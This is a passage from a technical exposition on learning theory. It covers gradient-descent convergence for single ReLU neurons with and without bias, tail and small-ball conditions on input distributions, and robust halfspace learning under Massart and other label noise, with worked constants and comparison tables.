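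Since σ never decreases, the first and last factors cannot have opposite signs, and the middle factor, the slope of σ, is never negative. Each input therefore contributes zero or more, so counting some contributions as zero cannot raise the average.

The proof uses only the inputs on which both neurons are active. For a ReLU, the outputs on these inputs are w·x and w*·x, and the slope is 1, so each input contributes ((w − w*)·x)².

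This expression depends only on y, the projection of x onto the plane spanned by w and w*. If u is the unit vector in the direction of w − w*, the dot product is at least

‖w − w*‖² · E[(u·y)² · 1{both neurons active}].

The last step keeps only the projections with ‖y‖ ≤ α, where the density is at least β. The average is then at least β times the integral of (u·y)² over a slice of the disc. If the angle between w and w* is θ, the slice has angle ω = π − θ. (The printed proof applies the restriction to x instead of y, which must be a slip. In 100 dimensions nearly all Gaussian inputs have length around 10, so hardly any would remain.)

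Yehudai and Shamir bound this integral by fitting two rectangles into the slice, and obtain

∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ (α⁴β / (8√2)) · sin³(ω/4) · ‖w − w*‖².

For other activations, the right side has an extra factor of κ², where κ is the smallest slope of σ between 0 and 2α, and w must have norm at most 2. The bound goes to zero as ω does, because no input activates two neurons that point in opposite directions.

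One can also calculate the integral exactly in polar coordinates. Its smallest value over all directions u is α⁴(ω − sin ω)/8, which is 12 to 15 times larger than the value from the rectangles.

For a Gaussian, any α is allowed, and the best choice maximises α⁴β = α⁴e^(−α²/2)/(2π). A wider disc includes inputs that count for more, but the density at its edge is lower. Setting the derivative to zero gives α = 2, so β = 0.0215 and α⁴β = 0.345.

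The table shows how loose each step is when the inputs are Gaussian and w is a unit vector perpendicular to w*.

| What the calculation counts | Value of ∇F(w)·(w − w*) / ‖w − w*‖² |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.295 |
| Inputs on which both neurons are active | 0.091 |
| Those projecting within distance 2, at density β | 0.025 |
| The same, using the rectangles | 0.0017 |

### From a good direction to convergence

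The theorem is useful only while w stays away from the direction opposite to w*. Starting within distance 1 of w* ensures this, because then w·w* > ½‖w‖² and the angle between the two vectors is below 90 degrees. The angle stays below 90 degrees because the distance keeps falling. Yehudai and Shamir prove that, for the ReLU and inputs no longer than B, each gradient step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − sλ/2, where λ = α⁴β/210 and the step size s is at most λ/(2B⁴). For unbounded inputs, the fourth moment E‖x‖⁴ can replace B⁴.

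The error thus shrinks exponentially, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. For a Gaussian in 100 dimensions, λ is 0.0016 and the fourth moment is 10,200, so reducing the squared distance by a factor of e could take 15 billion steps. Most of that count comes from a crude bound on the length of the gradient. For isotropic inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ‖w − w*‖, which replaces the fourth moment by 1 and reduces the count to 1.5 million in any dimension. Also using the exact integral reduces it to a few thousand.

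The learner does not know w*, so it cannot deliberately start within distance 1 of it. Yehudai and Shamir instead draw the starting weights w₀ from a Gaussian with very small variance centred on the origin. Near the origin, the sphere of radius 1 around w* is almost flat, so w₀ lands inside it with probability close to ½. They prove a similar result for SGD, where a single noisy step can increase the distance to w*. If the step size is small enough, w stays within distance 1 of w* with high probability, and the distance shrinks on average. One can rerun either method from new starting points and keep the best result, but the theorem gives no reason why a single run should usually work.

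If the marginal is spherically symmetric, meaning that rotations leave it unchanged, a single run of gradient flow almost always learns a ReLU. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. With a standard initialisation, the probability of failure is exponentially small in d. The proof shows that the angle between w and w* never increases. It pairs each projected input with its equally likely mirror image across the line through w. Whenever one of the two pushes w away from w*, the other pushes it back at least as hard. A second lemma shows that w does not shrink to zero.

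Without symmetry, the angle can increase. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions with target (1, 0) and Gaussian inputs of unit variance centred on (0, 1). Runs from three starting points on the far side of the origin all reached the target, but the angle initially grew and seemed to pass through every value up to 180 degrees. So a proof that relies on the angle staying below some limit cannot cover even a shifted Gaussian.

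### What can replace density at the origin

The difficulty so far comes from the flat half of the ReLU. If the slope of σ is at least κ > 0 everywhere, as for a leaky ReLU, the same calculation over all inputs gives

∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ κ² E[((w − w*)·x)²] ≥ κ²μ‖w − w*‖²,

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[xxᵀ], or equivalently the smallest mean square of v·x over all unit vectors v. For centred inputs this matrix is the covariance. Yehudai and Shamir conclude that gradient descent converges from any starting point if μ > 0 and the slope is also bounded above. (Their statement limits only the second moment of the inputs, but the proof uses the fourth.) The condition μ > 0 excludes only distributions that lie entirely on one hyperplane through the origin. The corners of the cube satisfy it with μ = 1, although some hyperplanes contain half of them.

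The d points on which the ReLU failed also satisfy this condition, with μ = 1/d. A leaky ReLU with κ = 0.1 learns from them, though slowly, since the constant κ²μ is only 0.01/d. Frei and colleagues found the same difference when labels are corrupted. Strictly increasing activations need only bounded inputs, while the ReLU also needs the lower density bound.

Even for a ReLU, the proof does not need data close to the origin. It needs the average of (u·y)² over the wedge where both neurons are active to be positive. If the projection is rotationally symmetric, this average equals

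E‖y‖² · (ω − sin ω)/(4π)

in the worst direction u, so it depends on the mean squared distance from the origin and not on how the distances are distributed. For the annulus and ω = 90 degrees it is 0.114, compared with 0.091 for a standard Gaussian. If we rescale the annulus to unit variance, the two values are identical, so the hole in the middle makes no difference.

A slab bound can also keep the average positive, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, show. Suppose both neurons are active with probability at least p. At most 2Uξ of the data lie in the slab |u·x| ≤ ξ, so at least p − 2Uξ lie outside it with both neurons active, and each of those inputs contributes at least ξ². The average is therefore at least

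ξ²(p − 2Uξ),

which is largest at ξ = p/(3U), where it equals p³/(27U²). For the annulus with w and w* at right angles, p = ¼ and the bound is 0.004. This is far below the true 0.114, but it is positive without any data near the origin. The slab bound prevents the data in the wedge from all lying close to the line u·y = 0, where the two neurons agree. It does not ensure that the wedge contains any data, so p must come from another source.

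### Neurons with a bias

Neurons in practice usually compute σ(w·x + b), where the bias b moves the threshold away from the origin. A common approach treats b as the weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. The lower density bound then fails, because every extended input is at least distance 1 from the origin. Vardi and colleagues show that the resulting difficulties are not only a matter of notation.

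In their simplest example, the inputs are uniform on a small ball of radius ρ in d dimensions, and the learner draws each weight in w and the bias b uniformly from [−1, 1]. Since w·x cannot exceed ρ√d, a neuron whose bias starts below −ρ√d is inactive on every input, and gradient flow never changes its parameters. With d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, this happens with probability 0.45. Without a bias, gradient flow on the same inputs would succeed with probability 1.

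Starting with b = 0, as software libraries often do, avoids this problem but not a related one. Suppose the data lie in a ball of any radius ρ and the target is active only on a thin cap at its edge, where x₁ > ρ − ρ/(2d²). With probability close to ½, the random starting direction points away from the cap, and no input activates both neurons, so the gradient contains no information about the direction of w*. Gradient flow shrinks w and lowers b, and the neuron never learns to respond to the cap. If the data are uniform on the ball, this failure adds negligible loss, because the cap contains an exponentially small share of them. But if half the data lie where x₁ > ρ − ρ/(4d²), the target outputs at least ρ/(4d²) there, and the remaining loss is at least ρ²/(64d⁴), which is large if ρ is large enough.

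These failures come from the shape of the loss. Without a bias, and under the lower density bound, the gradient of a ReLU's loss can vanish only at w* and the origin. With a bias, and inputs of length at most c, the gradient is also zero whenever −b/‖w‖ ≥ c, since the neuron is then inactive on all the data. These points form a cone on which the loss equals F(0), the loss of the zero neuron. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient in much of this region is exponentially small rather than exactly zero, which makes little difference on a computer with finite precision.

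Vardi and colleagues avoid the cone by tracking the loss instead of the angle. In the extended notation, where w includes the bias, expanding the square gives

F(w) = F(0) + ½E[σ(w·x)²] − E[σ(w·x)σ(w*·x)].

If F(w) is below F(0) by Δ, the last average must be at least Δ. Only inputs that activate both neurons contribute to it. If extended inputs have length at most B and w* has length 1, each contributes at most B²‖w‖, so both neurons are active with probability at least Δ/(B²‖w‖). This gives the required p, and the slab bound then ensures that the gradient points towards w*. With small enough steps the loss never rises, so w never reaches the cone, where the loss is F(0). Gradient descent therefore converges exponentially fast from any start with F(w₀) < F(0), at a rate proportional to Δ³/U². This argument uses a slab bound and bounded inputs, but no lower density bound.

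The lower density bound makes a random start good enough. For a very small w, the last term in the expansion is proportional to ‖w‖ and the middle one to ‖w‖², so the loss is below F(0) as long as some inputs activate both neurons. The bound guarantees such inputs if b starts at zero, w is within 135 degrees of the target's direction, and the target's threshold is not too far out. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the probability of an angle above 135 degrees is exponentially small in d.

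The same argument works for neurons without a bias. It raises the success probability in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem from near ½ to exponentially close to 1 without assuming symmetry, but it also requires the inputs to satisfy a slab bound.

The limit on the threshold is strict. If the target is active where v·x > τ for a unit vector v, the theorem requires τ ≤ α sin(π/8)/4, or about 0.096α. For Gaussian inputs and τ = 1, where the target is active on 16% of the data, α must be at least 10.5, and β is then about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. The theorem still guarantees convergence, but at a rate too slow to be useful in practice. Some limit is unavoidable, since in the thin-cap example the threshold is just below 2α if α = ρ/2. For a Gaussian, a target with a very high threshold is also rarely active, so the zero neuron already has a small loss.

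A second theorem by Vardi and colleagues relaxes the assumption of bounded inputs to a finite fourth moment, and its rate does not depend on the starting point. But it also assumes spherical symmetry, a target bias of zero or more, a disc with α above 3.5, and a start within distance 1 of the target.

Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*, allow both a bias and corrupted labels, and replace the lower density bound by a weaker condition. For any two orthogonal unit vectors u₁ and u₂, they require

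E[σ(u₁·x) | u₂·x = t] ≥ c · E[σ(u₁·x)]

for nearly all values t and some constant c > 0. In other words, knowing an input's position in one direction should rarely rule out a sizeable positive value in a perpendicular direction. A Gaussian satisfies this with c = 1, because the two projections are independent. The annulus satisfies it with c = 0.3 for all but 2% of the data, those nearest the rim. Awasthi and colleagues remark that even discrete distributions might meet this condition. Their theorem does not cover such distributions, however, because it also assumes a slab bound at every width, which no discrete distribution satisfies.

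## Tail bounds, and what they imply about slabs

Several of the proofs so far needed a limit on how far out the inputs lie, usually a maximum length or a finite fourth moment. A tail bound generalizes these limits. It requires that, for every unit vector v, P(|v·x| ≥ r) is at most some function of r that falls to zero. The faster the function falls, the stronger the assumption.

### From sub-Gaussian tails to bounded moments

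Four conditions are common, from strongest to weakest:

- **Sub-Gaussian:** P(|v·x| ≥ r) ≤ 2e^(−r²/K²) for some scale K.
- **Sub-exponential:** P(|v·x| ≥ r) ≤ 2e^(−r/K).
- **Polynomial:** P(|v·x| ≥ r) ≤ C/r^k for r ≥ 1 and some power k.
- **Bounded moments:** E|v·x|^p ≤ M for one fixed p, often 4.

Frei and colleagues write the sub-exponential bound without the factor 2. Taken literally, this version excludes every distribution with a hard margin, because a hard margin makes P(|v·x| ≥ r) equal 1 for small r > 0, where e^(−r/K) is below 1. They apply their theorem to such distributions, so they presumably left the factor out by mistake.

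The last two conditions are nearly the same. Markov's inequality turns a moment bound into the polynomial bound M/r^p. In the other direction, integrating a polynomial bound gives

E|v·x|^p ≤ 1 + pC/(k − p) for p < k,

so a tail slightly lighter than 1/r⁴ is enough for a finite fourth moment.

Hypercontractivity bounds a high moment in terms of the second moment. The form needed here is (E|v·x|^p)^(1/p) ≤ C·(E(v·x)²)^(1/2) for every v, and the full condition requires the same kind of bound for polynomials in x. Rescaling x doesn't change the condition, and for isotropic inputs it is the same as a moment bound.

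The table compares three distributions of v·x, all scaled to variance 1. The Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, but its tails fall only like 1/r⁵.

| Distribution of v·x | P(beyond 3) | P(beyond 5) | P(beyond 10) | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (sub-Gaussian) | 0.0027 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 3 |
| Laplace (sub-exponential) | 0.014 | 0.0008 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
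| Student-t, 5 degrees (polynomial) | 0.012 | 0.0013 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 |

Beyond 3, the Student-t distribution has slightly less mass than the Laplace distribution. Beyond 10, it has about 70 times as much.

These conditions limit the projections of x, but its length can still grow with the dimension. For example, if x is uniform on the corners of the cube {−1, 1}^d, its length is always √d, but P(|v·x| ≥ r) is at most 2e^(−r²/2) for every unit vector v, whatever the dimension.

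### Distant points and the square loss

The square loss gives distant points a large weight. The farthest 1% of points account for 8% of E(v·x)² for the Gaussian, 16% for the Laplace distribution and 18% for the Student-t. If we know only that the variance is 1, they might account for all of it, since v·x could be zero 99% of the time and ±10 otherwise. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) attributes the problem to the combination of heavy tails, which produce misleading sample points, and a fast-growing loss, which gives those points a large influence. A slower-growing loss can therefore help.

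The logistic loss, for example, grows only linearly. If an adversary may mislabel a share OPT of the data, the most harmful choice is the share farthest out. Under the bound e^(−r/K), these points contribute at most

K · OPT · (1 + log(1/OPT))

to the average of |v·x|. This expression, divided by the slab's half-width γ, appears in the 2021 error bound by Frei and colleagues for leaky ReLU networks. With OPT = 1%, it is 0.056K, so the adversary gains a factor of less than six by choosing distant points instead of points at distance K.

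### Clipping labels and inputs

Labels can also be extreme. In agnostic learning they may be arbitrarily large, but Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can clip every label to an interval [−M, M] at little cost. For a ReLU with target w* of length 1, the argument has two cases:

- If |w*·x| ≤ M, the target's output already lies in the interval, so clipping the label cannot move it farther from that output.
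- If |w*·x| > M, the output and the clipped label are both at most |w*·x| in size, so their squared difference is at most 4(w*·x)².

Clipping therefore adds at most 4E[(w*·x)² · 1{|w*·x| > M}] to the target's loss, and the tail bound determines how large M must be. To keep the added loss below 0.01, M must be about 3.8 for Gaussian inputs, 7.2 for Laplace and 15 for Student-t. To keep it below 0.0001, M must be about 4.9, 11 and 71, respectively.

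A tail bound also lets a proof treat unbounded inputs as bounded. Suppose we draw 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, or a million coordinates. If each coordinate exceeds r with probability at most 10⁻⁸, then with probability at least 99% none of them does. The sample is then indistinguishable from one drawn from a truncated distribution, and a theorem for inputs of length at most B = 10r applies. The required B is 57 if the coordinates are Gaussian, 130 if they are Laplace and about 560 if they are Student-t. Heavier tails require a larger B, which often appears in the bound on the number of steps or examples.

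### Noise in the gradient

Tail bounds also limit the noise in SGD's gradient estimates. With noiseless labels, one example's gradient for a ReLU has squared length at most ((w − w*)·x)²‖x‖². If we write ‖x‖² as a sum over coordinates and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each term, the average is at most

d · m₄ · ‖w − w*‖²,

where m₄ bounds the fourth moment of v·x for every unit vector v. For Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions, this is 300‖w − w*‖². The squared length of the true gradient is at most ‖w − w*‖², so a single example gives mostly noise. Averaging N examples divides the noise by N, which means that a few hundred examples per step are enough for the signal to emerge. If the fourth moment is infinite, this argument gives no bound at all. Wang and colleagues accordingly assume tails slightly lighter than 1/r⁴.

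Corrupted labels make the noise harder to control, because the errors may be largest where the inputs are largest. Wang and colleagues bound the average of the squared error times x_i² by splitting it at a radius r. Points where the coordinate x_i is at most r in size contribute at most r² · OPT. Beyond r, the clipped labels limit the error, and the tail bound limits how much those points contribute to the average. Heavier tails require a larger r and therefore more examples.

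For halfspaces, a weaker tail condition is enough to bound the gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the jump of a halfspace with a smooth step of width h, whose slope is at most of order 1/h however far the input is from the origin. For any isotropic inputs, the squared length of one example's gradient then averages at most 4d/h², so finite variance is enough for this part of their proof. They still need a tail bound to bound a halfspace's error in terms of its angle to the target halfspace.

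### From a planar density to a slab

The planar density bound U of Diakonikolas and colleagues doesn't by itself limit the probability of the slab |v·x| ≤ γ, because in a plane that contains v, the slab is an infinitely long strip of width 2γ.

A tail bound solves this problem. Let t(ε) be a radius such that at most a share ε of the data projects farther than t(ε) from the origin, in any plane. The part of the strip within that radius fits into a rectangle with sides 2γ and 2t(ε), so

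P(|v·x| ≤ γ) ≤ 4Uγt(ε) + ε.

We can choose the ε that gives the smallest bound. For a Gaussian, U = 1/(2π) and t(ε) = √(2 log(1/ε)). With γ = 0.1, the best choice is about ε = 0.025, which gives a bound of 0.198. The slab's true mass is 0.080, so using the plane to bound it gives a value about 2.5 times too large.

With heavier tails, the bound shrinks more slowly than the slab's width. Sub-exponential tails give a bound of order γ log(1/γ). Tails of order 1/r^k give order γ^(k/(k+1)), or γ^(5/6) for k = 5. The exponent k/(k+1) is the best possible, as the following example shows. Let x be uniform on the horn-shaped region of the plane where |x₁| ≥ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1/|x₁|^(k+1). The density is bounded, and P(|x₁| ≥ r) = 1/r^k for r ≥ 1. The part of the region where |x₁| ≥ γ^(−1/(k+1)) lies entirely inside the slab |x₂| ≤ γ, so the slab contains at least a fraction γ^(k/(k+1)) of the data.

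A heavy-tailed distribution can still give a thin slab mass roughly proportional to its width. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions* (Balcan and Zhang, 2017) studies densities f for which f^s is convex for some negative s. Log-concave densities are the limit as s approaches zero, and Student-t and Pareto distributions are heavy-tailed examples. Balcan and Zhang prove that when such a distribution is isotropic, the mass of a thin slab lies between two constant multiples of its width. The constants may depend on s and the dimension.

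Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain constants that do not depend on the dimension, but they require s ≥ −1/(2d + 3). A Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions has s = −1/(ν + d), so it qualifies only if ν ≥ d + 3. In 100 dimensions, it must have at least 103 degrees of freedom, which makes it almost Gaussian. One can instead check the planar projections directly. The projection of a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom onto any plane is the same two-dimensional Student-t, so U and t(ε) do not depend on d.

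### What the tail costs a halfspace learner

The same cut bounds the disagreement between two halfspaces at an angle θ. Their two wedges of disagreement have total area t(ε)²θ within the radius t(ε), so the halfspaces disagree on at most

U·t(ε)²·θ + ε

of the data. To guarantee an error of ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues need an angle of order ε/t(ε/2)². The width h of their smooth step shrinks in proportion to that angle, and the number of SGD steps grows like 1/h⁴. The number of examples therefore contains the factor t(ε/2)⁸.

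At a target error of 1%, this factor is about 13,000 for a Gaussian and 230,000 for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom. At 0.01%, the factors are about 150,000 and 570 million. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in both cases, but the guarantee for heavy tails soon becomes useless in practice as the target error shrinks. The eighth power probably comes more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of the problem.

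### The small-ball condition

A tail bound alone doesn't limit how much probability a thin slab can hold. The uniform distribution on the corners of the cube is sub-Gaussian, and some hyperplanes contain half of the corners. But a tail bound does imply a weaker kind of anti-concentration. If v·x has variance 1 and is rarely very large, it can't be close to zero nearly all the time, because its variance would then be too small.

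For isotropic inputs, the small-ball condition states this as

P(|v·x| ≥ u) ≥ q for every unit vector v,

with constants u and q greater than zero. For other inputs, u multiplies the root mean square of v·x.

The Paley–Zygmund inequality derives the condition from a fourth-moment bound. Write Z = v·x, with E[Z²] = 1 and E[Z⁴] ≤ m₄, and split the second moment at u < 1. Values below u contribute at most u². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the others contribute at most √(m₄ · P(|Z| ≥ u)). Hence

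1 ≤ u² + √(m₄ · P(|Z| ≥ u)), and so P(|Z| ≥ u) ≥ (1 − u²)²/m₄.

With u = ½ and m₄ = 3, the bound is 0.1875, while the true probability for a Gaussian is 0.617. For the Laplace distribution, the bound is 0.094 and the true probability is 0.493. For the Student-t, the bound is 0.0625 and the true probability is 0.547. The bound is loose for these distributions but nearly the best that the variance and fourth moment allow. For example, if |Z| is just below ½ with probability 0.78 and about 1.91 otherwise, the variance is 1, the fourth moment is 3, and P(|Z| ≥ ½) is only 0.22.

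Even a fourth-moment condition is stronger than necessary. Mendelson (2014) points out in *Learning without Concentration* that it is enough for the root mean square of v·x to be at most a constant times the average of |v·x|. A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom meets this condition, although its fourth moment is infinite.

Bounded inputs, on the other hand, need not satisfy any useful small-ball condition, as *Learning bounded subsets of Lₚ* (2020) notes for classes of bounded functions. For example, with the isotropic points on the coordinate axes described earlier, v·x is nonzero with probability only 1/d when v lies along an axis, so no single positive q works in every dimension.

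### Why linear regression needs no more

In linear regression, the labels are y = w*·x plus noise, and the learner picks the w with the smallest average squared error on N examples. Suppose first that there is no noise. The average squared error of w is then

(1/N) Σ ((w − w*)·x_i)².

To rule out a w far from w*, a proof only has to show that this average is not too small, so it doesn't matter if a few huge inputs make it much too large.

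Mendelson illustrates the difference with a variable Z whose size is 2√N with probability 1/N² and 1 otherwise. With N = 100, Z² averages 1.04. About 1% of samples of 100 draws contain a value of size 20, which lifts the sample average of Z² to almost 5. The sample average is too high far more often than a Gaussian's would be, but it never falls below 1. Concentration inequalities normally bound errors in both directions. No such two-sided bound can hold here with very high probability, so Mendelson's approach drops the upper bound.

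The small-ball condition gives the lower bound. For a fixed w, each example has probability at least q of contributing at least u²‖w − w*‖² to the sum. At least qN/2 of the N examples do so, except with probability exponentially small in N, so the average is at least (q/2)u²‖w − w*‖².

A further argument covers every direction at once. For isotropic inputs with fourth moments of at most 3, it requires about 117,000 examples per dimension with Mendelson's constants. With overwhelming probability, every direction v then has |v·x| ≥ ¼ for at least 4.7% of the sample. The constants are crude, but they depend on neither the dimension nor any higher moment. The result gives a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the data matrix, and *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) uses the small-ball method to get such a bound for heavy-tailed inputs.

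Noise adds a second term to the comparison between w and w*, the average of the noise times (w − w*)·x. This term grows in proportion to the distance ‖w − w*‖, while the first term grows with the square of that distance. Beyond some distance the first term is larger, so the learner cannot choose a w that far away. If the noise is independent of x, that distance is of order √(d/N) times the noise's standard deviation.

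An older theorem for bounded functions gives a bound that does not shrink as the noise does. Mendelson compares it with his own result on the corners of the cube, with the absolute values of the weights summing to at most R. For large N, the older bound on the squared distance is of order R²d/N, while his has the noise variance in place of R². With R = 10 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, his bound is smaller by a factor of 10,000, up to constants. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) extends the approach to examples that are not independent.

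The cube satisfies the small-ball condition because the fourth moment of v·x is at most 3 in every direction. This guarantees that a slab of half-width ½ holds at most 81% of the corners. It gives no better bound for a slab a thousand times thinner, and in the direction (e₁ − e₂)/√2 both slabs hold exactly half the corners. Linear regression, unlike halfspace learning, can tolerate this much mass in a thin slab because a small change in w changes every prediction only slightly.

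The condition is also too weak for a ReLU. It counts inputs on both sides of a hyperplane, so it doesn't ensure that any of them activate both the candidate and the target. Mendelson's theorem also requires a convex class, and ReLU neurons do not form one, since the average of two ReLU neurons is generally not a ReLU neuron.

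## Well-behaved distributions: the three conditions together

For their theorem on Massart noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues combined a lower density bound, an upper density bound and a tail bound into one condition. They call an isotropic marginal (U, R, t)-bounded if its projection onto every plane has a density p with three properties:

- p(y) ≥ 1/U at every point y within distance R of the origin.
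- p(y) ≤ U at every point y.
- For every ε between 0 and 1, the projection lies at distance t(ε) or more from the origin with probability at most ε.

Many papers call such distributions well-behaved. The first property is the lower density bound from the previous sections, with α = R and β = 1/U.

Using U for both density bounds removes a parameter but makes the bounds less accurate. A Gaussian's planar density peaks at 0.159 and falls to 0.097 at distance 1. With R = 1, U must therefore be at least 10.4, so the second property allows densities 65 times the Gaussian's peak.

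Every isotropic distribution satisfies the third property. In any plane, the squared distance from the origin averages 2, so Markov's inequality gives t(ε) ≤ √(2/ε). A better tail bound only reduces t(ε) and therefore the number of examples needed.

### How the definition varies

Later papers adapted the definition to other kinds of label noise. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* replaces U and t with an envelope τ(r), an upper bound on the density at distance r. For Tsybakov noise, *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) gave an algorithm whose running time has an exponent on d that grows like log²(1/ε). A few months later, *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) removed that growth.

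| Label noise | Projections | Isotropic? | Lower density | Upper density | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massart | planes | yes | 1/U within R | U | radius t(ε) |
| Adversarial | planes | yes | 1/U within R | envelope τ(r) ≤ U | τ(r) and r·τ(r) have integrals of at most U |
| Tsybakov, first algorithm | planes | yes | L within R | U, as an optional extra | exponential |
| Tsybakov, polynomial time | three-dimensional subspaces | in the theorem, not the definition | L within R | U | exponential, as an optional extra |

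The polynomial-time algorithm needs three dimensions because it divides each input x by its inner product with the current guess w, then projects the result onto the space perpendicular to w. A plane in that space, together with w, spans three dimensions. *Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov noise* (2021) uses a similar definition for learners that choose which labels to request.

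### From angle to disagreement

Two halfspaces at an angle θ disagree on two opposite wedges, each θ wide. The lower density bound puts at least R²θ/(2U) of the data in each. Together with the upper bound from the previous section, this gives

(R²/U)·θ ≤ P(disagreement) ≤ U·t(ε)²·θ + ε.

The left side implies that a halfspace with a small error points in nearly the right direction, and the right side implies the converse.

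For a standard Gaussian, the exact probability is θ/π. To test the bounds fairly, we can use the true planar densities, replacing 1/U on the left with e^(−R²/2)/(2π) and U on the right with 1/(2π). The left side is then largest at R = √2, where it equals θ/(eπ). The right side is smallest at ε = θ/π, where it equals (θ/π)(1 + log(π/θ)).

| Angle | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
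| 30° | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.465 |
| 1° | 0.0020 | 0.0056 | 0.034 |
| 0.01° | 0.000020 | 0.000056 | 0.00060 |

The lower bound is too small by a factor of e at every angle. The upper bound gets slowly looser as the angle shrinks, because it uses the peak density everywhere in the wedges out to t(ε). With the shared constant U = 10.4 instead of the true peak, the upper bound at 1 degree would be 0.73.

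The envelope τ avoids the logarithm. If the density at distance r is at most τ(r), the wedges contain probability at most 2θ∫τ(r)·r dr, which is θ/π times the integral of τ over the plane. Since that integral is at most U, the halfspaces disagree on at most Uθ/π of the data. For a Gaussian, τ can be the density itself, so the integral is 1 and the bound is exact.

One can also weaken the lower density bound. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) imposes it on the density of v·x in every direction v rather than on planes. The annulus satisfies this version, since every line through its hole still crosses some data. For halfspaces the weaker version is enough. Suppose that v·x has density at least L near zero for every v, and that planar densities are at most U. Choose v perpendicular to the line that bisects the two wedges.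 The slab |v·x| ≤ γ holds at least 2Lγ of the data, and the part of it outside the wedges fits into a rectangle of area 4γ²/tan(θ/2). The wedges therefore hold at least

2Lγ − 4Uγ²/tan(θ/2),

which equals L²·tan(θ/2)/(4U) for the best γ. For a Gaussian and small angles this is 0.125θ, slightly better than the 0.117θ from the planar bound. The argument works because two halfspaces disagree on both wedges, so the data may lie in either. The proof for a ReLU needs data in one particular wedge.

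All of this applies to halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin. Halfspaces with different thresholds can point in the same direction and still disagree on much of the data. According to *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), earlier robust algorithms for log-concave inputs cannot handle thresholds because they rely on the angle, and *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) describes the same limit for Massart noise.

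This limit no longer holds for adversarial noise. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) achieves error C·OPT + ε in polynomial time for any threshold and any log-concave marginal with a density. Massart noise still seems harder in this respect. The algorithm in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) has a sample complexity in which the exponent of d grows as ε shrinks and the target becomes more lopsided, even though the inputs are Gaussian.

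### A loss that looks only near the boundary

Under Massart noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues minimise the classification error with its jump replaced by a ramp. Let r rise in a straight line from 0 at −γ to 1 at γ, and stay constant outside that interval. The loss is

L(w) = E[r(−y · w·x/‖w‖)].

As before, only examples in the slab |w·x| ≤ γ contribute to the gradient, because the ramp has slope 1/(2γ) inside the slab and is flat outside it.

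Suppose that w has length 1 and makes an angle θ below 90 degrees with the target w*. Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to w for which w* = cos θ · w + sin θ · u, so that turning w towards u also turns it towards w*. The loss does not depend on the length of w, which means that the gradient has no component along w. A small step downhill moves w towards u at a rate proportional to

(1/(2γ)) · E[(1 − 2η(x)) · sign(w*·x) · (u·x) · 1{|w·x| ≤ γ}].

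An input helps if u·x and w*·x have the same sign and hurts if their signs differ. Massart noise multiplies each input's average contribution by 1 − 2η(x). This factor is at least 1 − 2η, so the noise can weaken a contribution but never reverse it.

Inside the slab, the signs can differ only when |u·x| ≤ γ/tan θ. The harmful inputs therefore lie in two small rectangles that touch the origin, each with sides γ and γ/tan θ. The two density bounds now settle which group of inputs wins:

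- The lower bound guarantees enough helpful inputs. The part of the slab where |u·x| is between R/(2√2) and R/√2 has area √2·γR, so it holds at least √2·γR/U of the data. Multiplying by the smallest possible pull gives a total of at least (1 − 2η)R²/(4U). The width γ cancels, because a narrower slab holds fewer inputs but has a steeper ramp.
- The upper bound limits the harmful inputs. Their rectangles hold at most 2Uγ²/tan θ of the data, and each input's pull is at most 1/(2 tan θ). The total is at most Uγ²/tan²θ, which shrinks with the square of the width.

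A narrow enough slab therefore makes the harmful inputs negligible. With γ = (R/(4U))·√(1 − 2η)·sin θ, the gradient has length at least (1 − 2η)R²/(8U) for every w whose angle to w* lies between θ and 180° − θ. Any w with a smaller gradient is therefore within an angle θ of w* or −w*.

For Gaussian inputs without noise, the classification error is θ/π, which rises with slope 1/π, or about 0.318, at every angle and has a sharp corner at zero. The ramp only rounds off that corner, so the gradient stays large until w almost reaches the target. With the best choice of R, the lemma guarantees a slope of only 0.015.

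Standard convergence theorems for SGD require a gradient that changes smoothly, but the ramp's slope jumps at its corners. The algorithm therefore uses the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−z/h)) instead. Inputs outside the slab now contribute a little to the gradient, but their influence shrinks exponentially with |w·x|/h. The proof follows the same outline, and the guaranteed size of the gradient falls to (1 − 2η)R²/(32U).

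### The algorithm and its sample size

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Start from a unit vector and run SGD with one fresh example per step, rescaling w to length 1 each time.
2. Put every w visited, and its opposite −w, on a list. The convergence theorem guarantees only that one of the visited vectors has a small gradient, and that vector may be close to −w*.
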